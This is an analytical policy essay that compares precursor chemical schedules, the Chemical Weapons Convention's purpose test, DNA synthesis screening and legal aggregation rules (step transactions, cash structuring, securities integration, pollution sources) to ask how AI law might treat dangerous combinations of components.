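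In March 2025, three months after the latest additions to the schedules took effect, officials used the notice system to stop a 3-tonne shipment of a newly listed chemical. According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the shipment could have produced 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl. Channel Africa reports that the system covered more than 34,000 planned shipments of controlled precursors in 2025.

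The Commission's list of fentanyl precursors has not grown since December 2024, when seven were under international control. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* counts the same number as of May 2026.

### Listing whole families

Regulators have tried to shorten the delay by listing related chemicals together, including some that traffickers have not yet used. In 2024 the Commission added 16 close relatives of chemicals used to make amphetamine-type drugs. Canada extended its control of one fentanyl precursor to the chemical's derivatives and analogues. China listed every member of three chemical families that international controls cover only in part.

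A definition that covers a whole family of chemicals can easily include lawful products, but the 16 chemicals added in 2024 had no known legitimate use and no regular trade, so prohibiting them had almost no effect on honest companies. INCB has asked governments to take special measures against other chemicals without recognised lawful uses. It also shares a watch list of unscheduled chemicals with governments and industry, and runs a voluntary system for giving notice of their export.

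China controlled all fentanyl-related drugs as a class in 2019. It had supplied 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that the United States seized from shipments in 2016 and 2017, but officials have since found almost none coming directly from China, according to the Congressional Research Service. Chinese suppliers shifted to selling precursors to producers in Mexico. Controlling a whole class of drugs can cover a drug's substitutes and still leave its ingredients available.

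China has been adding precursor chemicals to its export controls individually. In September 2026 it raised the number of chemicals that need a permit for export to the United States, Mexico and Canada from 16 to 18, according to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026). Exports of the same chemicals to most other countries need no such permit, so a trafficker could try to route them through a third country. Martinez's *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply* (2026) argues that chemicals designed to fall outside the list also weaken the controls. Chinese police figures in Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026) support this argument, with 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors reported seized since 2025.

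The distillation provision in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was roughly a family definition for AI models. But few AI components resemble the 16 chemicals with no lawful use, and a family definition for scaffolds would cover ordinary coding agents.

### Suppliers, substitutes and shared records

Giommoni and colleagues judged that 14 of the 37 controls they reviewed were effective. These were both closures of large suppliers, five of the ten wholesale controls and seven of the 25 retail controls. The proportions are only a rough guide, because the reviewers may have counted one fall in 1995 twice, and some of the retail controls count as effective only because police found fewer laboratories. Other events may also have affected the results of seven of the 26 studies. Still, controls did best when they cut off a supplier or ingredient that large producers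 needed.

Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the success of 1995 to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes their doubt that this success could be repeated for cocaine and heroin, whose supply was less centralised. Yet the effects of controls on those two drugs have generally lasted longer. In 2006, for example, the United States listed a close substitute for a cocaine-processing chemical that it had controlled since 1989. The share of Americans who reported using cocaine in the past year then fell by 32% and showed little recovery over the next eight years. Cocaine supply was also changing for other reasons, so the listing may not explain the whole decline.

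The likely explanation is that when a few companies supply most of an ingredient, closing one causes a large, immediate shortage. How long the shortage lasts depends on how easily producers can find another supplier, ingredient or country. Methamphetamine producers had all three options and recovered within months or a few years, while heroin and cocaine producers had fewer good substitutes.

Shared records helped most when someone used them to ask whether a purchase made sense. Governments estimate how much of certain precursors their countries lawfully need, and INCB queries planned shipments that would exceed or nearly reach the estimate. The estimate covers all the buyers in a country, so recruiting more buyers does not hide the total. Pharmacy logs were also shared, and much faster, but they were only used to check each person's purchases against a fixed limit, which an organiser could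 get around by recruiting more people.

A few companies train the most capable AI models, which makes supply as concentrated as it was for methamphetamine precursors in 1995. But a producer uses up a precursor with every batch and has to buy more, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, so cutting off the supplier would not create a shortage. A schedule therefore suits hosted models and rented computing power better than published weights, because their users have to keep returning to the supplier. It suits scaffolds least, since a programmer who cannot obtain a listed one can easily write a replacement.

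## Purpose tests and screening for chemicals, explosives and synthetic DNA

Drug producers can get round a schedule by switching to an ingredient not yet listed. The international ban on chemical weapons closes this gap by also covering unlisted chemicals that someone intends to use as weapons. The rules on explosives precursors and synthetic DNA depend on lists, but also require sellers to consider the customer and the order.

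### A ban that does not depend on a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, Article II defines every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless it meets two conditions. The holder must intend it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity must be consistent with that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

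Suppose a waterworks keeps ten tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The chlorine meets both conditions, so it is not a weapon. If an armed group with no waterworks held the same ten tonnes, an inspector couldn't observe the group's intention but could measure the quantity, which would be evidence against any peaceful explanation.

Article II also defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, munitions and specially designed equipment "together or separately", so a country cannot escape the ban by storing a nerve agent in one place and the empty shells in another. The ban covers binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until firing, because each chemical counts as a precursor.

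The Convention also has three schedules, but they mainly determine which chemicals a country must declare and let inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses except as weapons, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. A country has to declare a phosgene plant only if the plant produces more than 30 tonnes a year, and chlorine is not in any of the schedules.

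### Salisbury

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, one of the nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals did not include the Novichok agents.

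The Convention prohibited the attackers' nerve agent anyway, since murder is not a permitted purpose. A ban on listed chemicals alone would not have covered it.

Changing the schedules took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, and member states accepted it on 27 November 2019 in OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). They adopted a Russian proposal the same day. The additions, which Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* describes as Novichok agents and carbamates, took effect on 7 June 2020. That was 600 days after the first proposal and 27 months after the attack.

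The delay in listing Novichok affected only declarations and inspections, whereas a similar delay in drug control would have left traffickers free to trade the unlisted chemical. A defence laboratory that makes a tiny amount of Novichok to test gas masks has a permitted purpose, so the ban doesn't apply to it. Since June 2020, however, such work has been subject to Schedule 1's strict checks.

### Syria

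Syria joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, and international teams oversaw their removal and destruction. Inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration, which Syria amended repeatedly. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, which it denied.

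Investigators also attributed several chlorine attacks to government forces, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. Chlorine was harder to control than sarin because Syrian cities needed it to treat their water, and the government did not have to declare ordinary stocks. The ban applied as soon as somebody set chlorine aside for use as a weapon, but outsiders could not tell when that happened, so investigators had to establish the purpose from the remains of attacks.

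The Convention does provide a stronger power, the challenge inspection, which lets one member demand a search anywhere on another's territory at short notice. No government used it in the Convention's first 25 years. When the members penalized Syria in 2021 for using chemical weapons, the penalty was mild: they suspended its voting rights at the OPCW.

A purpose test can therefore make an act illegal without giving anyone a way to detect it. An AI law modelled on Article II could ban holding any set of components for an attack on, say, a power grid, and would need no compute threshold. It would cover even the person in case 3, who uses several services separately. But the condition about type and quantity would help much less than it does with chemicals. Ten tonnes of chlorine in a private garage would be suspicious, but one copy of a general-purpose model is consistent with almost any purpose.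 The nearest equivalent to quantity may be the number of agents someone runs. For example, it would be suspicious if a two-person web design business ran 5,000 agents and had a collection of hacking tools.

### Explosives precursors in shops

The EU's rules on explosives precursors, Regulation 2019/1148, have applied to shops and their customers since February 2021. They cover chemicals that people also use to bleach hair, clean swimming pools and fertilise fields. Members of the public may buy each restricted chemical only up to a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide the limit is 12% by weight, so ordinary hair bleach stays on sale. A member state may license individuals to buy stronger solutions, up to 35%. Businesses may buy restricted chemicals for their trade, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months.

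The regulation limits chlorates and perchlorates, two related groups of salts, to 40% each, and one provision adds their percentages together when a mixture contains both. A product with 25% of one and 20% of the other is below both limits, but it is restricted because the total is 45%. Adding the percentages makes sense because the salts, unlike a model and a code interpreter, can serve much the same purpose.

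The regulation also has a second list of chemicals that the public may buy at any strength. For these and the restricted chemicals, sellers must report a suspicious transaction to the national authorities within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, insists on paying a large sum in cash, or wants "quantities, combinations or concentrations" that are unusual for lawful use. Because the warning signs include unusual combinations, a shop can report a set of purchases even if each item is ordinary. The seller needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion, a lower standard than the knowledge that American export law requires.

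A 2015 German case, under an earlier version of the regulation, shows how such reports can help. Staff at a hardware shop near Frankfurt told the police about a customer who had bought an unusual amount of hydrogen peroxide and given a false name. Officers found a pipe bomb in his home, and the authorities cancelled a cycle race they feared was his target. A court later convicted him of weapons and explosives offences but ruled that a terrorist plan had not been proved.

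The evidence for the regulation's overall effect is much weaker than the evidence on drug precursors. According to its preamble, the earlier version helped reduce the threat, but the EU tightened the rules because criminals could still obtain the chemicals. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, since it could rise because there are more plots or because shop staff are more alert. Attacks are too rare to show quickly whether the regulation works. If a country averaged four bombings a year, it would have two or fewer in about 24% of years by chance alone.

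### Why short pieces of DNA are hard to judge

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, whose order carries biological instructions. Companies known as providers make DNA to order, so researchers don't have to extract it from an organism. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, researchers can now make long sequences and assemble them into genes or the complete genomes of bacteria and viruses. Some laboratories can make DNA themselves with benchtop machines.

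A synthetic DNA provider screens an order by comparing it with a database of "sequences of concern", such as those from dangerous viruses. This works well for a complete gene, but a fragment is harder to judge because it usually does nothing until someone joins it to others, and harmless organisms may contain the same sequence. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging short fragments together with the rest of the order, or with other orders. It suggests measuring how much of a gene or genome the fragments cover and looking for signs that the customer could assemble them.

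Screening DNA fragments one by one can miss a set that is dangerous when combined, just as testing AI components separately can miss a dangerous capability of the whole system. But treating every fragment that matches part of a dangerous sequence as a threat would delay much ordinary research.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which covers synthetic DNA and RNA. As a condition of funding, researchers who received federal money for life sciences could buy these only from providers that followed the framework.

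According to the Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, providers first had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order. From 13 October 2026 they would have to check each stretch of 50, and also detect shorter sequences that could form a sequence of concern when the same customer bought them together or in several orders over time. This was an aggregation rule, but it combined only one customer's orders, and the center lists no duty to compare them with orders placed at other providers.

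When an order matched the framework's list, the sale depended on a purpose test. The provider had to verify that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution and had a legitimate need for the sequence, and to ask whether anyone else would receive it.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The older framework's stricter screening duties had been due to start three weeks earlier. The new policy takes effect in phases and will apply in full from October 2027.

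| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length screened | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own statement | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies the screening service |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop machines | Checks on buyers, with built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline exceptions |

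The new policy is much easier to enforce. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes how formal verification and a public list of approved suppliers replace suppliers' own statements. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

Like the framework, the policy applies only to research with federal funding. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but still sees a weakness in orders split among several suppliers. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST would receive enough money to do its part in time.

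### What a single provider cannot see

Each DNA provider sees only its own orders, so a provider that calculates what share of a dangerous gene a customer has bought will get too low a figure if the customer has bought other parts of it elsewhere. Shared records are harder to use for DNA than for cold medicine, because pharmacies can add up grams, whereas DNA fragments matter only if they fit together.

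A government could require providers to send their records to a national database. But customers can buy abroad, so countries would have to share the data with one another. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper by the developers of SecureDNA, describes such sharing as unlikely. It proposes using SecureDNA, a free screening service run by a non-profit organisation, to detect when fragments of the same controlled sequence accumulate across suppliers. The service would alert the suppliers or the police, and suppliers could then pause orders in progress and demand proof of authorisation for the remaining pieces. SecureDNA encrypts sequences before checking them, so it can find a match without reading the customer's order.

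Encryption partly addresses the main objection to shared records, which is confidentiality. A sequence may be a company's most valuable secret, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that providers generally promise in their contracts not to disclose customers or their sequences to third parties. Some providers regard this promise as critical to their business. A central database would also be an attractive target for thieves. Even with encryption, an alert must eventually identify the customer to someone, so the contracts would need an exception.

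Cost is a separate problem, because the price of DNA is falling while the number of orders grows. If an expert needs an hour, at $60, to review a flagged order, the review adds 1% to the cost of a $6,000 gene but doubles the cost of a $60 set of fragments. A free service removes the cost of the software, but not of the expert. Shared records would also produce some false alarms, since an honest laboratory may use several suppliers to get lower prices or faster delivery.

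Keeping records without sharing them is a more modest option. FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) calls on Congress to require both screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Separate records would let investigators trace purchases after an incident and may deter some people who know the records exist, but they would not reveal a dangerous combination while someone was still assembling it.

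The SecureDNA proposal is stronger because it could stop the last pieces from being delivered. Its success would depend on how many suppliers joined. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, which would still leave some purchases out of any shared record. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

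AI providers likewise see only part of the task when a person uses several services to complete it, and sharing records would raise similar objections about privacy and cost. DNA screening services can compare a fragment with the known sequence of a dangerous virus, but AI providers have no complete reference text of a cyberattack to compare with a single request for help with a piece of code.

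## Aggregation rules in tax, banking, securities and environmental law

The 2024 DNA framework would have counted one customer's orders together, so that nobody could avoid screening by buying a gene in short pieces. Without such a rule, splitting something to stay below a limit is usually legal. An American law of 1862 taxed bank cheques of $20 or more at two cents each. In 1873 the Supreme Court remarked that a careful person who owed $20 could lawfully avoid the tax by paying with two $10 cheques.

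An aggregation rule treats formally separate acts, holdings or facilities as one when applying a limit. Its drafters need a linking fact, which is a reason to combine certain pieces and leave out others. Tax, banking, securities and environmental law mostly use four: one person controls the pieces, they belong to one plan, they are close together in time or place, or they depend on one another to work.

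### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in a company called Monitor. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had given her the shares, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend. But the tax code did not tax shares that an owner received as part of a corporate "reorganization", which included moving assets to a new company with the same owner.

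Gregory therefore set up a new company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September Averill dissolved and passed the Monitor shares to her. She sold them immediately for $133,333.33, deducted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The government wanted to tax the whole $133,333.33 as a dividend, so routing the shares through Averill had reduced the taxable amount by $57,325.45.

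In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the government. It accepted that each step matched the words of the statute and that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that a reorganization had to reorganize some business, and Averill never had any. The Court treated the steps together as an owner taking shares out of her own company.

### Three tests for joining steps

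Later courts developed the step transaction doctrine, which combines the steps of a plan and taxes the overall result. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's description of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to save tax. Courts have used three tests to decide when to ignore the stops:

- **Binding commitment:** the taxpayer was already legally obliged to take the later steps when taking the first.
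- **Mutual interdependence:** the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones.
- **End result:** the steps were parts of a single transaction that the taxpayer intended from the outset.

According to Tax Notes, meeting any one of these tests is usually enough. Courts seldom use the binding commitment test, which is easy to avoid by leaving the later contracts unsigned.

The other tests have limits too. In the U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer held separate options on three parcels of land, and the IRS wanted to treat the purchases as one. The purchases had a common buyer and purpose, but each made sense on its own. The court refused to combine them because the buyer had no obligation to take all three parcels and could have bought any of them separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

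The end result test depends on when a plan began, which can be hard to establish. In the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), a financing company had arranged in 2006 and 2007 who would bear the losses on an investment. In December 2011 it sold the investment to a bank at a loss and paid the bank $24 million from a reserve account. A subsidiary of the bank had bought a stake in the company the day before the sale, so the loss became non-deductible when the IRS treated the sale and the payment as one transaction. The appeals court sent the case back because the lower court had considered only the company's intent in 2011 and had not first decided when the series of transactions started.

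The same difficulty would arise with an AI system that someone builds over several years. A programmer who writes a scaffold in January cannot have planned to use it with a model announced in June.

American courts can also deny a tax benefit if a transaction lacks economic substance, meaning that it does little except save tax. In April 2026 a divided appeals court used this doctrine to reject a $110 million refund claim by the telecommunications group Liberty Global, as Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026) reports. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the judges assessed the company's restructuring as a whole, even though some steps may have been ordinary business transactions, to which the doctrine would not normally apply.

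This approach makes it harder to hide a scheme among ordinary steps but also makes the law less predictable. Alston & Bird's *Liberty Global* (2026) warns of a risk to companies that rely on the literal wording of detailed tax rules, and notes that the court gave no test for when the doctrine applies. Companies can at least ask a tax adviser and set money aside for a possible bill, while a software developer who had to guess whether a combination of components was legal would have less help.

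### Cash reports and structuring

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. They have to add up a customer's transactions on the same day, whatever the customer's motive. Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore require a report, while the same deposits on Monday and Thursday do not. But since 1986 it has been a crime to "structure" transactions, which means dividing them to prevent a report. This crime depends on the customer's purpose and can cover any number of days and banks.

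Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in October 1988. When he returned a week later to pay in cash, the casino told him it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for any amount. It lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. He paid off $76,000 of the debt with eight such cheques, and no bank filed a report.

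Ratzlaf admitted that he had been avoiding the reports, and a jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The statute punished people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal.

The majority thought that people might split cash for fairly innocent reasons. It gave the example of a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars. The four dissenters replied that someone who splits tens of thousands of dollars specifically to avoid a reporting rule they know about has had enough warning that the law regulates large cash payments.

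Congress sided with the dissenters that September and removed the word "willfully" from the offence. Prosecutors now have to prove that a person split the transactions, knew that banks must report large ones and intended to prevent a report, but not that the person knew splitting was a crime. Victor Williams argues in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes* that the court's stricter reading may still apply to other financial and regulatory offences that use the word, so anyone drafting a new aggregation rule should be careful about using "willfully".

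### Seizures from small businesses

The court's example of the shop owner proved realistic. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money mainly for structuring. The IRS made these seizures through civil forfeiture, which allows the government to take property without convicting its owner.

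The auditors could determine where the money came from in 278 investigations. In 252 of these (91%), they found no evidence that it came from a crime or that the owner had used it in one. Most involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 per case.

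Agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and generally questioned the owners only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered it. Only one owner in the 252 cases took the case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

These figures do not mean that 91% of people who structure deposits are innocent. Many of the owners may well have broken the structuring law itself, and TIGTA thought that the patterns in many cases could indicate tax avoidance. Agents who found drug money might have brought the case under other laws, which would have kept it out of the sample. But Congress created the reports to detect crime, and in these cases agents were largely enforcing the ban on avoiding reports for its own sake.

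In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The IRS later wrote to owners about recovering their money, and in 2019 Congress put a similar restriction into law.

An AI provider that looked for divided tasks would also be tempted to infer a purpose from a pattern. A customer who splits a long job among several accounts may be hiding an attack or only avoiding a usage limit. If customers avoiding limits were much more common, freezing accounts before investigating would mostly affect them.

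### Separate offerings of securities

A company that sells shares or bonds to the American public must normally register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about itself. Many companies use exemptions instead. The best-known exemption allows private sales to any number of "accredited" investors, who are mostly wealthy people and institutions, but to no more than 35 others. A company with 60 non-accredited investors could try to stay within the limit by selling to 30 of them in each of two offerings.

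To prevent this, the SEC can "integrate" the offerings, or treat them as one. In 1962 it listed five factors to consider: whether the offerings are part of a single plan of financing, involve the same class of security, take place at about the same time, bring in the same kind of payment and serve the same general purpose.

In *SEC v. Murphy* (1980), a federal appeals court used these factors to treat the sales of about 30 cable television partnerships as one offering. The partnerships had about 400 investors in total, or about 13 each, so each sale looked small and private on its own. The court treated the sponsor behind the partnerships as the issuer because their success depended mainly on him. Forming a new legal entity for each sale therefore did not keep the sales separate.

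The factors were much less helpful to an honest company planning its next offering. Fenwick's *SEC Adopts Amendments Facilitating Opportunities for Access to Additional Capital* explains that the SEC never specified how much weight each factor carried or how many had to be present, and that applying them was largely subjective. A company that guessed wrong could lose its exemption, which would mean it had sold unregistered securities and might have to give investors their money back.

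The SEC gradually added safe harbours, conditions that guarantee separate treatment. In November 2020 it replaced the five factors with Rule 152, which has four broad safe harbours. The simplest covers offerings at least 30 days apart, down from six months, according to Olshan's *The SEC Rebuilds the Integration Principles Guiding Concurrent Private and Public Offerings*. The others cover employee share plans and sales abroad, registered offerings that follow certain private ones, and offerings open to public advertising that begin after an earlier offering has ended.

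Mondaq's *SEC Amendments to Exempt Offering Rules Become Effective* explains that, outside the safe harbours, a company can keep its offerings separate by showing that each complies with the registration rules or qualifies for an exemption. This brings the law back towards testing each piece separately. Skadden's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Exempt Offering Framework* (2020) describes the lack of clarity that led to the change. The SEC also wanted to make it easier for companies to raise money.

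A shorter waiting period gives a company more chances to use the same exemption. With six months between offerings, it could sell to 35 ordinary investors about twice a year, or 70 people. With 30 days, it could do so up to about 12 times, reaching

12 × 35 = 420 people.

The SEC therefore added a separate limit of 35 such investors in any 90 days, which reduces the total to about 140 a year. It also denied the safe harbours to anyone using them in a scheme to evade registration. This combination is fairly sensible because honest companies can rely on dates and numbers, while the SEC can still use a purpose test against a scheme that complies only on paper.

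### When several facilities are one source of pollution

Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility generally needs an operating permit as a "major source" if it could emit 100 tons of an air pollutant a year. A company could avoid this requirement by counting each chimney separately, so regulators add up the emissions of everything in a single source. To count as a single source, operations must have the same industrial classification code, be on contiguous or adjacent land and be under common control (Horder, 2012, *Scope of the Single Source Doctrine*).

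Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed sulphur compounds from natural gas. It also owned about 100 wells that supplied the plant, spread over 43 square miles and up to eight miles away, according to Morgan Lewis' *Aggregation of Emissions Units for Purposes of Defining “Major” Sources*. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, and each well or flare could emit less. If the plant's figure were 99 tons and each well added half a ton, the total would be

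99 + (100 × 0.5) = 149 tons.

Neither side disputed common control or industrial classification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that the wells and the plant were also adjacent because they were "truly interrelated", working as a unit to produce one product. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument 2–1 in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012). It held that "adjacent" in its ordinary meaning concerns physical distance, and that the agency could not substitute a functional relationship. The nearest flare was about half a mile from the plant, and the court told the EPA to reconsider whether the sites were close enough.

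Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. According to Vinson & Elkins (2012), she thought that whether two facilities are near enough to count as adjacent depends partly on how closely they work together. This has some force, because half a mile may be close for two parts of a gas field and far for two shops. However, the EPA's own history supported the majority. When the agency wrote the test in 1980, it considered including functional relationships but decided against it, because judging them would be too subjective and make the rule hard to predict.

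In 2016 the EPA adopted a more exact definition for the onshore oil and gas industry. Equipment is adjacent if it is on the same site, or on sites within a quarter of a mile of each other that share equipment. Functional dependence therefore counts only over a short distance, and Summit's plant and its nearest flare would fall outside the definition however much they depended on each other. A company can now check on a map whether its sites are close enough to be aggregated, but it can also avoid aggregation by placing them more than a quarter of a mile apart.

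### Irish bogs and the total effect of small projects

EU law goes further by considering projects that belong to different people. A 1985 directive requires authorities to assess the environmental impact of any project likely to have significant effects before approving it. Ireland applied the directive through size thresholds, requiring an assessment to plant more than 70 hectares of new forest, extract peat from 50 hectares or reclaim 100 hectares of land for another use.

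Ireland already had an aggregation rule for forests, which added adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But it did not add land planted by anyone else. The Pettigo Plateau, a large intact bog, covers about 2,097 hectares. Thirty unconnected developers could each have planted 69.9 hectares and covered all of it without an assessment, since

30 × 69.9 = 2,097.

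According to Ireland, planting there had in practice covered only a very small area. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96, the European Commission had better evidence from elsewhere. A survey of the Burren, a limestone landscape known for its plants and archaeology, had found 59 newly reclaimed sites totalling 256 hectares. They averaged about 4 hectares, so almost nothing farmers there were likely to do would reach the 100-hectare limit. Peat extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive, yet no peat project in the country had ever had an assessment. At Clonfinane Bog, extraction began on less than 50 hectares in 1994 and had passed the limit by the time anyone raised the question in 1996.

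Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved deliberate abuse of the limits. The court held that the Commission did not need to prove it, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish rules. The Commission had also pointed out that evidence about projects below a threshold is hard to gather. Evasion is generally hard to measure for this reason, since an act that stays under a reporting limit often leaves no official record.

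Ireland lost on two grounds. It had considered only the size of projects, although a small one can destroy a sensitive site, and it had left developers able to escape assessment by splitting projects. The court asked whether all the projects a threshold excluded, "viewed as a whole", were unlikely to have significant effects. By that standard, a compute threshold for AI would have to be low enough that the models below it, taken together, posed no serious risk. No current AI law requires anyone to assess that combined risk.

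*Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a compendium of EU rulings, puts splitting and cumulative effects under the same heading, but they are different problems. Splitting is usually planned by one developer, while cumulative effects can come from unconnected people who are not trying to evade anything.

### Comparing the linking facts

| Rule | What joins the pieces | Whose acts it adds up |
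|---|---|---|
| Step transactions | An intended result, a binding commitment or mutual dependence | The participants in one plan |
| Daily cash total | The same customer and the same day | One customer at one bank |
| Structuring | A purpose of preventing a report | One person and any knowing helpers |
| Integration, 1962 factors | Plan, timing, purpose and type of security and payment | One issuer |
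| US pollution source | Common control, adjacency and industry | One owner or operator |
| EU impact assessment | The likely combined effect on the environment | Anyone with a project that contributes |

Common control is often the easiest link to prove, because company records usually show who owns what. It is also fairly hard to avoid by creating new legal entities if a court will look behind them, as one did with the cable television partnerships. For AI, a common control test would easily group a thousand copies of a model that one company runs on the same task. However, one company can control two unrelated things, so pollution law adds further conditions.

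Rules that group acts by a common plan are the hardest to evade by rearranging the acts, because a plan can span many banks, companies and months. But these rules require proof of what a person intended. Tax courts can find it in contracts and internal memos, years after the event. The IRS agents who seized deposits had much less evidence, and they often treated the pattern of deposits as proof of the plan.

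Closeness in time or place is easy to check and gives people certainty, but evaders can wait or move. A limit based on physical distance would be of little use for software, since a model in Oregon can call a tool in Finland in a fraction of a second. A time limit is more useful. An AI provider could, for example, add up all the agents an account runs in a day, although an attacker could spread the work over a month.

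Functional dependence comes closest to joint capability because it concerns what the pieces do together, but it is hard to decide where to stop. Summit's plant depended on its wells, but also on a pipeline, an electricity supply and customers. Tax courts can apply a test of interdependence because they examine a completed series of steps with a known beginning and end, which a regulator who must decide in advance does not have.

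Dependence between components may be easier to measure in AI systems than in industrial facilities. A tester can remove a code interpreter from an AI system and rerun the same task in an afternoon, whereas nobody can easily remove a gas well to find out how much a plant needs it. Dependence measured this way is less subjective than the kind the EPA decided not to judge in 1980, as long as somebody has already chosen which components to test.

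Whether a rule requires all of its linking facts or only one matters as much as which facts it uses. Several sites count as a single pollution source only if they meet every condition, so a company can escape the rule by avoiding whichever condition is easiest to avoid, for example by putting more distance between two sites. The step transaction doctrine in tax law has three tests, and the government wins if it can prove any of them. Requiring every fact protects ordinary businesses, while requiring only one catches more schemes. A legislator could require only one when the consequence is having to run a test or file a report, and all of them when it is a fine or a prison sentence.

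### Why strangers' acts are seldom added together

Most of these rules cover one actor who divides its own activity, partly for reasons of fairness. Ratzlaf knew how many cheques he had bought, and Summit knew how many wells it owned, so each could calculate the total and obey the law. A person who deposits $6,000 cannot know that a stranger has deposited $5,000 at the next counter, and the total of two unrelated deposits has no significance anyway.

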